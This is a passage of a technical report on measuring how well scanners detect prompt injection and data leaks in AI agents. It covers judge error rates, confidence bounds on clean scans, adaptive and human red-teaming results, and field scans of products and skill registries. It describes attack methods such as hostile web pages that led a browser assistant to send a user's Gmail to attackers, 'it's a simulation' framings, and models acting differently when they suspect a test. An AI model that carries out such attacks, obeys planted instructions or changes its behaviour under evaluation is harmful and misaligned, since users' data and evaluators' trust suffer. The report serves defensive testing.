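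Exact matching misses altered secrets. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, human reviewers found leaks in 100 of 200 outputs. Exact matching found 88 of these and missed 12 that revealed useful information without repeating any protected item exactly. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) tests leak detectors on secrets that an agent has encoded, paraphrased, split or released gradually over a conversation. A scanner can decode common formats before searching, but *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) argues that anticipating every possible transformation would be difficult.

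*AgentLeak* searches for canaries, then for structured data such as identification numbers, and uses a model to find paraphrased leaks. Combining these methods covers more cases, but a hit from the model is weaker evidence than a recovered canary, so a scan report should show which method produced each hit.

#### Invented system prompts

When an attacker asks for an agent's system prompt, the model may make one up. An invented prompt for a support agent might include instructions to be polite, protect customers' privacy and keep the prompt secret. A word matcher would count this as a leak, and a model judge that has never seen the real prompt would have little basis for rejecting it.

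*Just Ask* (2026), which extracts system prompts from models and coding agents, had to check whether the extracted text was genuine. For Grok 4.1 Fast, it compared the text with the prompt xAI had published and found a semantic similarity of 0.89. For Claude Code, it used a prompt that others had recovered from the program's files. It also treated agreement between repeated extractions as evidence, although a model could produce the same false text each time.

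The shop has an easier task because its developers know the real prompt. They can compare the reply with that prompt, or plant a canary in the prompt and check whether the reply contains it. A similarity score alone could mislead them, since most support agents have similar instructions and a good guess might score well. A distinctive rule or the exact canary in the reply would be stronger evidence of a leak.

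#### A checked side effect

A message on the attacker's test server proves that an email was sent, whatever the agent wrote about it. But a check for such side effects finds only those its author thought to look for, and it can mistake normal work for an attack. Nguyen and colleagues used both a model judge and automatic checks of files, accounts and network requests, and the two methods disagreed on 10.8% of runs.

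In about three-quarters of those disagreements, only the judge reported a success. The team read 50 of the cases and found that the agent had often begun to follow the planted instruction without producing the effect the check required. Where only the automatic check reported a success, the agent had usually done something its task needed anyway, such as writing a file, that happened to match the check's pattern.

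The method used to decide whether an attack succeeded can change which model looks safer. According to the judge, attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 29.9% against Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. According to the automatic checks, the rates were 19.6% for GPT-5.4 and 16.2% for Llama. Before comparing two agents, the shop would have to decide whether to count attempts to obey an attacker or completed harm.

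### Recovering the true rate

Suppose a scanner makes 2,000 attacks and 100 of them (5%) succeed. Its judge catches 63% of the successes, as in garak's worst case in 2024, and wrongly flags 5% of the failures, an illustrative figure. The judge then reports 158 successes, of which 63 are real and 95 are false. The reported attack success rate is 7.9% instead of 5%, and about 60% of the reported successes are false.

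These errors also make a repair look less effective than it is. If the developers cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 7.9% to 5.6%. Even an agent that resists every attack would appear to fail 5% of the time. For a very weak agent, the scanner would understate the rate, reporting 34% when the true rate is 50%.

Let t be the true success rate, p the reported rate, s the share of successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The reported rate combines the real and false hits:

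p = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the example, t = (0.079 − 0.05) / (0.63 − 0.05) = 0.05, the true rate. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model judges.

To use the formula, developers need estimates of s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) obtains them from a calibration set, a sample of results with known correct labels, and adds a confidence interval to the corrected rate. The calibration set must include attacks that the judge marked as failures, because checking only the reported successes shows how many are false but not how many real ones the judge missed. In the example, the judge marks 1,842 attacks as failures and is wrong about only 37 of them, so a random sample of 100 of these would contain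 about two missed successes.

The formula assumes that the human labels are correct and that the judge has the same error rates in the scan as in the calibration set. The second assumption is often doubtful, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy changed with the attack and the target model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that developers can reuse a calibration for another model only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Developers who change their model or add a new type of attack should therefore label a new sample.

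*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the judge must also do better than guessing, which means s must be larger than f. When s and f are close, dividing by their difference magnifies small errors. Even with a better judge, a small calibration set makes the corrected rate unreliable. If the set contains 100 failed attacks and the judge wrongly flags five, the true f could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. For a reported rate of 7.9%, the formula could then give a corrected rate as high as 9% or an impossible negative number.

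The mix of successes and failures also affects garak's F1 grades. The judge in the example would score 0.75, or "good", on a calibration set that was half successes. If only 5% were successes, it would score 0.49, or "moderate", because a larger share of its hits would be false.

The correction estimates how many attacks succeeded but not which ones, so someone still has to read the 158 reported hits to find the 63 real ones. It also doesn't help when a broken judge reports zero, as the food-ordering agent's quality gate did. A gate that never detects the relevant failures will report zero however many there are.

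## What a clean scan shows: repeated, adaptive and human attacks

Suppose the shop's developers run 100 attacks on the support agent and the scanner reports no successes. That rules out an agent that fails often, but an agent that fails on 1% of attacks would still pass more than a third of such scans. The value of the result depends on how many attacks were run and, even more, on which ones.

### What zero successes can rule out

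If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean scan would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean attempts, the bound is about 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, at least 95% of such scans would have found a successful attack.

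| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a clean scan if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

The first row applies to garak's agent_breaker probe, which makes at most five attempts per tool by default. Even if those attempts were independent, a clean result for the email tool would not rule out an attack that works almost half the time.

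By the same arithmetic, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. Anyone can file a ticket with the shop, so 300 tries take little effort, although each failure gives the staff a chance to notice.

A scan usually makes fewer independent attempts than the number it reports. garak sends each prompt five times, so 20 prompts produce 100 replies. If the agent treats each prompt much the same way every time, those replies provide little more evidence than 20 independent attempts, and the upper bound on the attack success rate is closer to 14% than 3%. Similarly, running the same 100 prompts every night for a month does not give 3,000 independent attempts. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every success. If the judge misses 40% of them, the true rate could be as high as about 5% after 100 clean verdicts.

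### An average over the attacks in the scanner

The bound applies only to the kinds of attack the scanner sampled, and to the deployment as it was on the day of the scan. For example, a bound from 100 chat messages does not cover attacks through attachments.

Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every prompt works one time in a hundred, or that one prompt in a hundred works every time. In the second case, an attacker who has found a working prompt needs only one attempt.

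The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found large differences of this kind. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each scenario, an agent works on an ordinary request and comes across planted instructions to do something harmful. CAISI tested an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

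On five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. It didn't approach 100%, as it would have if every attempt had an independent 57% chance, because the tasks differed so much. For example, the agent often ran a malicious script but seldom completed a large theft of files. The shop should therefore ask for a separate result for each harmful outcome, since a low average could hide one serious action that the agent performs readily.

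A scanner can also rely too heavily on a few techniques. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) built an attacker that works through a catalogue of 34 ways to construct an injection. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, 31 of the 34 succeeded at least once. Another attacker, Climbing the Hill, which uses a model trained for the task, broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI but succeeded with only 21 techniques. Developers who fixed everything it found could still be vulnerable to at least ten others. The comparison favours AutoPI because the catalogue used to measure coverage also guided its attacks, but AutoPI still covered more techniques when Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successes.

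Even an adaptive attacker can overlook a technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, where the model withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, the model held out in only 36%, so the general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

A clean result may also mean that the agent cannot do the harmful task. To check, Damianakis and Psounis gave their target each harmful task as an ordinary user request, up to 50 times, and counted the tasks it completed at least once. The shop could do the same in its test copy by asking the agent directly to look up the test customer and email the record. If the agent cannot do that, its failure to obey a planted instruction is little evidence that it resists such instructions.

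### Attacks designed for the target

*PIPETTE* (2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In machine learning it often describes an attacker who knows which defence is in place, while in security it describes one who revises the attack after seeing how the target responds. The same attacker can be adaptive in both senses.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team's automated attacks run in a loop that proposes attacks, scores the target's responses and uses the most promising attacks to write the next batch. Attack success rates ended above 90% for most of the defences.

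*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar loop that rewords earlier attacks and favours those that break new tasks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) gave an attacking model 15 rounds to break an agent that remembers nothing between rounds. The table compares both papers' results with those of CAISI and AutoPI.

| Test | Target | Fixed or first attack | Stronger attack | What changed |
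|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% | People wrote new attacks for this model |
| Nasr and colleagues | Meta SecAlign, trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% | Automated search |
| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini | 38% | 71% | Better starting prompts, then automated search |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 3% | Reuse of attacks tuned on o3-mini |
| Jain and colleagues | Three leading models | 0–1% | 8.3–19.0% | 15 rounds instead of one |
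| Damianakis and Psounis | Qwen3.6-35B | 10.4% | 24.4–84.1% | Five attack methods, 32 to 601 attempts per scenario |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.1% | 5.2–6.2% | The same five methods, 50 to 601 attempts per scenario |

The rise in attack success from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests is the clearest evidence that fixed attacks can badly understate a weakness. CAISI developed the new attacks with the UK AI Security Institute, using some of the workspace tasks, and measured them on others, so the attacks had not simply been fitted to the test. They also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might succeed against the shop without knowing much about its systems.

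The increase in Jain and colleagues' test is harder to interpret, because the attacker got more tries as well as the chance to learn. If each round had a 1% chance of success, 15 independent rounds would produce at least one success 14% of the time without learning. Repetition could account for much of the increase, though probably not all of it for a model whose attack success rate started near zero.

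Much of AgentVigil's improvement came before its search began. AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded 38% of the time against o3-mini. AgentVigil's larger collection of starting prompts raised this to 63%, and ten rounds of search added eight percentage points. A scanner's developers could get much of the benefit by collecting better fixed attacks.

Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs an agent twice and compares its tool calls. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time when given no information about how it worked and 95% of the time when given full details. Against filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider attacking the shop would not see. The team tested whether each defence could be broken, regardless of the resources required,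 so its rates do not predict how often a casual fraudster would succeed.

### When more effort gains little

Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted attacks much better than the other targets. The fixed attack broke four of 97 scenarios, and the best of the other methods broke six, despite hundreds of attempts on each. The difference could be chance. These low counts are far stronger evidence of resistance than a clean scan with fixed prompts. However, AutoPI's attacks came from Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that was itself easy to break, and a stronger attacking model might have found more successful attacks.

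Meta SecAlign and Haiku 5.5 would look similar in an ordinary scan, since fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time against SecAlign and 4.1% against Haiku. Stronger attacks succeeded 96% of the time against SecAlign and about 6% against Haiku. The attackers and their budgets differed, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is large. The shop therefore cannot tell from a low score on fixed attacks whether its model would resist stronger ones.

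An attack tuned against one model can work less well than a handwritten attack on another. AgentVigil's attacks, refined against o3-mini, succeeded less often than handwritten ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no more often on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing different models' results against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, because Gray Swan trained it against Claude models. A model from another company might look safer than Claude simply because Shade was not trained against it.

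Using several attackers reduces this problem. When Jain and colleagues pooled the attacks of three leading models, they found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker had found. The targets also had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. A business whose agent does similar work to that scenario would learn little from the overall rates.

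### What human attackers add

People still find attacks that automated search misses. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, fixed attacks never succeeded, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants together broke every case. A case counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so a single hired tester would probably break fewer in an afternoon.

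*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition, which covered 13 leading models. Gray Swan ran it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by placing instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

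The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. They succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025.

Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, but participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. If the shop ran 100 independent attempts of the same quality against an agent with that success rate, it would get a clean scan about 61% of the time. It would need roughly 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

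Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. The organisers removed exact duplicates but not reworded copies, so part of the rise probably came from participants reusing attacks that had already worked.

The rates could be too high or too low as estimates of a real attacker's success. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which most real attackers would not. But each rate averages over beginners and experts, and a small number of skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so an expert who attacked the shop could do better than the average participant.

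Attacks that beat strong models also tended to beat weaker ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern. For scanner makers, this means attacks collected from a weak model are a poor test of a strong one.

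The competition's organisers published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, chosen because none of them worked on any of the closed commercial models. A scanner built only from those 95 would probably report those models as clean, because the organisers left out every attack that had worked on them.

### Passing a familiar test

A public test is less useful if the system being tested was trained on it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) examined this problem in injection detectors, the small classifiers that some guardrails use to screen tool results before an agent reads them.

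Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service agents, without running a language model, which produced tool results that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls and marked any result that changed as injected. Liu tested 15 detectors on these results and on BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless items so that the comparison was fair.

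A detector's rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo. PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, caught 95.1% of the attacks there but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 items from BIPIA. None of the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA results were in that data, so PIGuard had not memorised the test, but it had learned from similar attacks in the same kinds of email and table. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing instructions it had seen and 55.8% of those containing new ones, so familiar wording did not help when the surrounding material was unfamiliar.

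The Horizon-Labs detector did best on both agent benchmarks, and its training data had no detectable overlap with either. Horizon-Labs trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, identify training on chat messages as a common weakness of open-source guards, because attacks on agents arrive in tool responses.

Liu studied detectors, not scanners, so the lesson applies most directly when the shop's own deployment includes a detector. If the detector's training data and the scanner's attacks come from the same public collection, a clean scan mainly shows that the two match. The detector might still miss the same attack in one of the shop's own ticket records.

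Static scanners that classify skills have a similar weakness, as their falling scores on new collections showed earlier. The evidence is less direct for the agent's model, because companies rarely publish what they trained it on. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic, in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted. A scanner that tested only tool results would have recorded the improvement and missed the new weakness.

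In the competition, attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.51% of the time, compared with 4.82% for attacks on agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training. They did not test that explanation, and the coding scenarios differed from the others in other ways too.

The shop can guard against familiar test cases by planting attacks in copies of its own tickets and customer records and keeping some of them private. It can also use Liu's method to check for false alarms with little effort, by replaying ordinary tool results through the detector and counting how many it blocks. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless results on AgentDojo, including a message confirming a password change, and would have interrupted about 60% of the tasks.

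### Agents that suspect a test

A capable model might notice that the shop's test copy is artificial, and behave differently from how it would with real customers.

Alignment tests examine whether a model will deceive people or cause harm by its own choice. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during such tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. A good result could therefore be partly due to the model's belief that it is being tested.

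This may not carry over to prompt injection. An agent that obeys a planted instruction has usually mistaken an attacker's text for a legitimate request, so it need not have decided to misbehave. An agent that suspects a test might read a strange document more carefully, so the scan would understate the risk. The suspicion could also make it careless, because sending an invented record to an invented address harms nobody.

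The competition results hint that agents may be careless when they believe nothing is real. The largest family of near-identical successful attacks presented the situation as a simulation, and it worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. But those attacks also claimed special authority over the model, so they don't show the effect of that belief on its own. None of the injection experiments above compared agents that suspected a test with agents that did not.

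The shop could make that comparison itself by planting the same instruction in two test copies, one with obviously artificial records and one with records that look like its real ones, and running each many times. If the success rates differed clearly, the developers should rely on the realistic copy. Searching the agent's written reasoning for words such as "test" is a weaker check, because a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

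### What regular rescanning is good for

Rescanning is most useful for catching known flaws that return after a change. Suppose the developers stop the support agent from emailing customer records to outsiders. Six months later, a colleague rewrites the system prompt, switches to a cheaper model or gives the email tool wider permissions, and the old attack works again. If the developers saved the attack, the planted records and the rule for judging success, a scan can find the flaw before customers are exposed to it. They should also scan regularly, because the model's supplier may update it even when the shop changes nothing.

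One clean run is not enough to confirm a repair. In the canary test described earlier, data left the system in four of 20 runs. An unrepaired agent with that 20% rate would pass a single run 80% of the time and five runs in a row 33% of the time. Its chance of passing every run drops below 5% only after 14 runs. Even then, the developers could conclude only that the rate had probably fallen below 20%. They would need about 300 clean runs to conclude that it was probably below 1%.

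Repeated runs matter even for attacks that have already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on the same models, many failed, although nobody had fixed the flaws.

Old attacks are much less informative about new weaknesses. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested resisted previously known attacks much better than the version before it, but the new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. A team that upgraded its model and reran its old scan would have seen only the improvement. It would have needed new attacks written for the new model to find the remaining weaknesses.

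## Scans of real platforms and public registries

Most of the tests described so far used flaws that researchers had planted, or test copies of an agent that they could reset. Field scans look for unknown flaws in products, servers and skill libraries that people already use. They can show that a weakness exists outside the laboratory, but nobody has a complete list of the real flaws to compare the scanner's results against, so the value of a finding depends on how the researchers checked it.

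### Grades of evidence

Evidence from a live system ranges from a suspicious reply to a result that outsiders have repeated.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious reply | The agent wrote something outside its job | The text may be invented, and no action may have followed |
| Recovered canary | Protected data left the agent | The agent may guard real data differently |
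| Checked side effect | The attack wrote a file, ran a command or sent a request | Customers' set-ups may differ from the tester's |
| Vendor's confirmation or public record | The vendor accepts the flaw, or a public catalogue lists it | Neither requires anyone to repeat the attack |
| Independent reproduction | Other people got the same result with their own set-up | The attack may still succeed only rarely |

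The order is rough, since a command that the tester watched run can be better evidence than a vendor's polite email reply. But vendors can settle some questions that outsiders cannot. For example, outsiders usually can't plant a canary in a product's system prompt, so they can't easily tell a leaked prompt from an invented one until the vendor compares it with the original.

The usual public record of a flaw is a CVE ID, a number in an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The organisations that assign these numbers often rely on the finder's report. Flaws in hosted services may never get a number, because the vendor repairs its own servers and customers have nothing to update. A missing CVE ID is therefore weak evidence that a finding was wrong.

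Independent reproduction is rare. Vendors repair the flaw, model suppliers change the model, and researchers often withhold the working attack.

### Tests of running products and servers

The table below compares four tests. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes trials of an attack tool, HouYi, on commercial products. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for flaws in open-source agents using AgentFuzz, and *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for flaws in MCP servers. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the security firm's audit of an AI browser for its maker, Perplexity.

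| Test | Targets | Permission | Findings | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HouYi | 36 commercial applications | Ordinary public access, with vendors told afterwards | 31 obeyed an injected instruction | 10 vendors |
| AgentFuzz | 20 open-source agents | The team ran its own copies | 34 flaws in 14 agents | Working attacks on all 34, and 23 CVE IDs |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 repositories of MCP servers | The team ran its own copies | 106 flaws | Observed effects for all 106, and 67 CVE IDs |
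| Comet audit | One browser, before launch | The vendor hired the auditors | Four kinds of injection that stole email | Data reached the auditors' server, and the vendor acknowledged the gaps |

#### HouYi

HouYi is of historical interest because it targeted the chat and writing tools of 2023. Its team first tried published attacks on ten products, and these partly worked on two. HouYi instead inferred what each product did from its documentation and replies, generated an injection to suit that product, and revised it based on the response.

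The scan tried to make each product do five things: reveal its system prompt, write unrelated code, add a phrase to an answer, write spam, and ask users for personal information. It counted a product as vulnerable if any of these worked. Only 13 of the 31 vulnerable products revealed what looked like a system prompt. Many of the other successes let a stranger use the vendor's paid model for free, which costs the vendor money but doesn't expose customers. Even that means little for a general chatbot, because it is meant to answer questions on any topic.

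The team checked each success by hand and asked providers whether leaked prompts were genuine. Writesonic, a writing assistant, confirmed that its leaked prompt was genuine. Only the team's own checks support the findings for the other 21 vulnerable products.

#### AgentFuzz

The 34 flaws that AgentFuzz found were in the software around the model. An attacker types a request, the model passes part of it to a tool, and the tool's code runs that text as a command or a database query. AgentFuzz first scans the agent's code and lists the places where this could happen, which totaled 828. A language model writes ordinary-sounding requests that should lead the agent to one of these places. AgentFuzz checks whether a harmless marker reaches it and rewrites the request if it does not.

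A model might refuse a damaging command even if it lets a harmless marker through, so the researchers replaced the markers with damaging commands by hand. All 34 flaws remained exploitable, although 14 required extra persuasion of the model and five required a sandbox escape. The researchers also noticed that agent developers tended to rely on written instructions to reject dangerous requests, rather than on firmer checks in the code.

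Running the agent helps AgentFuzz avoid the false reports that LLMSmith, an older static tool, produces. On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith reported 342 flaws, of which ten were real, while all 34 of AgentFuzz's reports were real. A scanner that only traces code can take fewer resources to run, but somebody then has to check its reports. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used another code-tracing tool to examine 75 open-source repositories, and developers confirmed seven flaws and fixed five.

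#### VIPER-MCP

VIPER-MCP works similarly but on a far larger scale. It traces data through a server's code from a tool's inputs to dangerous operations, then has an agent try to trigger each suspected flaw. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only when the agent chose the right tool, the attacker's text reached the dangerous operation, and something observable happened. In bytebot, an agent with 11,000 stars on GitHub, a tool for writing files inserted the file path, unchecked, into an administrator-level command. An attacker could use this to take over the isolated container bytebot ran in.

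The agents often disrupted attacks without detecting them. In a server called context-sync, the model kept changing the attacker's odd-looking text into a normal file name. VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds of revision before the attack worked, so a single attempt would have missed a real flaw.

The choice of attacking model mattered even more. On 130 servers with known flaws, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 when GPT-5.4-mini wrote and judged the attacks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in those roles, it triggered flaws in at most two, because Haiku refused to write the attacks. A user who saw only the number of findings could wrongly conclude that the servers were secure.

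#### The Comet audit

Trail of Bits tested the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser in April 2025. The auditors first mapped how the assistant's tools could move data between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. They then built web pages containing hostile instructions disguised as security checks, system messages, requests from the user or advice on summarising. When a user asked the assistant to summarise one of these pages, it opened the user's Gmail account and sent the contents to the auditors.

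One of the attacks worked only because it contained accidental typos. When the auditors corrected them, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent. A scanner that tested only the corrected version would have recorded a successful defence.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said that the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. However, PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that several research groups announced critical flaws in Comet between August and October 2025. One group was from Brave, which makes a rival browser with its own assistant. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* gives Brave's account. The groups independently found the same general weakness as the auditors through different attacks, so repairing the known attacks had evidently left others open. Trail of Bits has also exploited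 weak isolation in several AI browsers, in some cases to leak data from one website to another.

### What the scans missed

Researchers can calculate recall in a test with planted flaws because they know how many flaws exist. To calculate it for a real product, they would first need another method that finds every flaw, and that method would make the scanner unnecessary.

HouYi failed on five products. Three used specialised models that may have been poor at following other instructions, but the researchers suspected that a carefully designed attack might still work on another of the five. The Comet audit is also limited because it lists successful attacks without counting failed attempts. It therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed or how many other ways to attack Comet remained.

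AgentFuzz's reported recall of 97% is based on 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself. The researchers also checked a random 83 of the roughly 794 places in the code that AgentFuzz had cleared, which gives better evidence. They found one real flaw, in which an agent stores the attacker's text and runs it later in the same chat. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws in total, for a recall of roughly 77%. With only one case in the sample, the true number of misses could be anywhere from one to about 50.

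VIPER-MCP caught 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers (92%), but 67 of the 130 were in the collection because VIPER-MCP had discovered their flaws during the large scan. If it found all 67 again, as one would expect, it caught 53 of the other 63 (84%). Two rival scanners caught 47 and 35 of the 130, but they were also tested on the flaws VIPER-MCP had discovered, which made them look worse.

The 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories also cannot be used to estimate how common such flaws are. VIPER-MCP covers three types of coding fault in three programming languages, and it cannot fully test a server that depends on an outside service unavailable during the scan. Many of the repositories without a finding may be sound, but the scan does not distinguish them from those it could not properly test.

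### Registries where the scanners disagree

Public skill registries often show scanner verdicts beside each skill. ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, shows verdicts from a scanner based on a language model, a static scanner and VirusTotal. Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the three in *After the Party*, using a copy of ClawHub's listings from June 2026.

All three scanners gave a verdict on 61,990 skills. At least one flagged 24,148 of these, or 39%, but all three flagged only 446. The scanner based on a language model flagged 15,874 skills that the other two did not.

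Some disagreement is reasonable because a malware checker and a model reading English instructions look for different things. "Flagged" also covers different levels of severity. The model-based scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. Blocking every suspicious skill would remove more than a third of the library, while blocking only those it rated malicious would provide almost no protection.

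To see which verdicts were right, two reviewers with security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if something in it deserved human review, even if it wasn't malicious.

| Scanner on ClawHub | Recall | Share of alarms that were right | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a language model | 61% | 67% | 19% |
| Static | 22% | 75% | 5% |
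| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 15% |

The reviewers would still have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Clean badges from every scanner are therefore poor evidence that a skill needs no attention. However, these rates describe a pool of only 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March. Skills that had changed since then or appeared later were excluded, so the rates may not hold for the whole library.

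User feedback on ClawHub gives little help in judging skills. About 78% of listings had no stars and no comments, while 85% of the skills whose text Xiong and Zhang could read contained signs of sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using the network.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found even less agreement between scanners on Skills.sh, a catalogue that mostly points to code on GitHub. The study compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by only one, and 33 by all five.

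The reported share of dangerous skills can depend heavily on the date of the scan as well as the scanner. VirusTotal marked 36% of ClawHub's skills as failing in data that Holzbauer and colleagues collected around March 2026, but only about 8% in the June data. The library nearly doubled in that period, and the scanner or the meaning of its labels may also have changed.

#### Adding the surrounding project

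Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many alarms were false because the scanners looked at each skill alone. A skill that runs server commands may seem suspicious by itself but normal inside a project for managing servers. For 2,887 cases flagged by both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based scanner, they had a language model compare the skill with the project around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

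This is a cheap way to sort alarms, at about one cent per skill, but 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of flagged skills that were malicious. The sample left out ClawHub, whose skills have no surrounding project on GitHub, and Guo and colleagues collected their 703 malicious examples there. The model also read only part of each project. Two researchers checked 20 projects by hand and judged all 18 that were still available to be benign. By the calculation given earlier for clean scans, that result is consistent with up to 15% of projects being malicious.

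An attacker can also copy a respectable project. One malicious skill in a different collection was a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, plus three lines that made the agent upload the user's files. Such a skill would be almost entirely consistent with the rest of the copied project.

### How rare targets produce false alarms

That copied skill comes from the best-documented search of this kind, reported in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026 the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two community registries. Text rules and a language model flagged 4,287. The researchers ran each in an isolated container stocked with fake keys and passwords, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address. Two researchers then reviewed all of them and confirmed 157 as malicious.

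Taken at face value, these numbers show that a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms. The first step wrongly flagged 4,130 of the 98,223 other skills, a false positive rate of only 4.2%, but just 157 of its 4,287 alarms were right, a precision of 3.7%. Precision depends on the recall s, the false positive rate f, and the share m of skills that are malicious.

precision = s × m / (s × m + f × (1 − m))

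The table applies this formula to a scanner that catches every malicious skill and wrongly flags 4.2% of the others.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test collection | 96% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 0.16%, as in the two registries | 3.7% |

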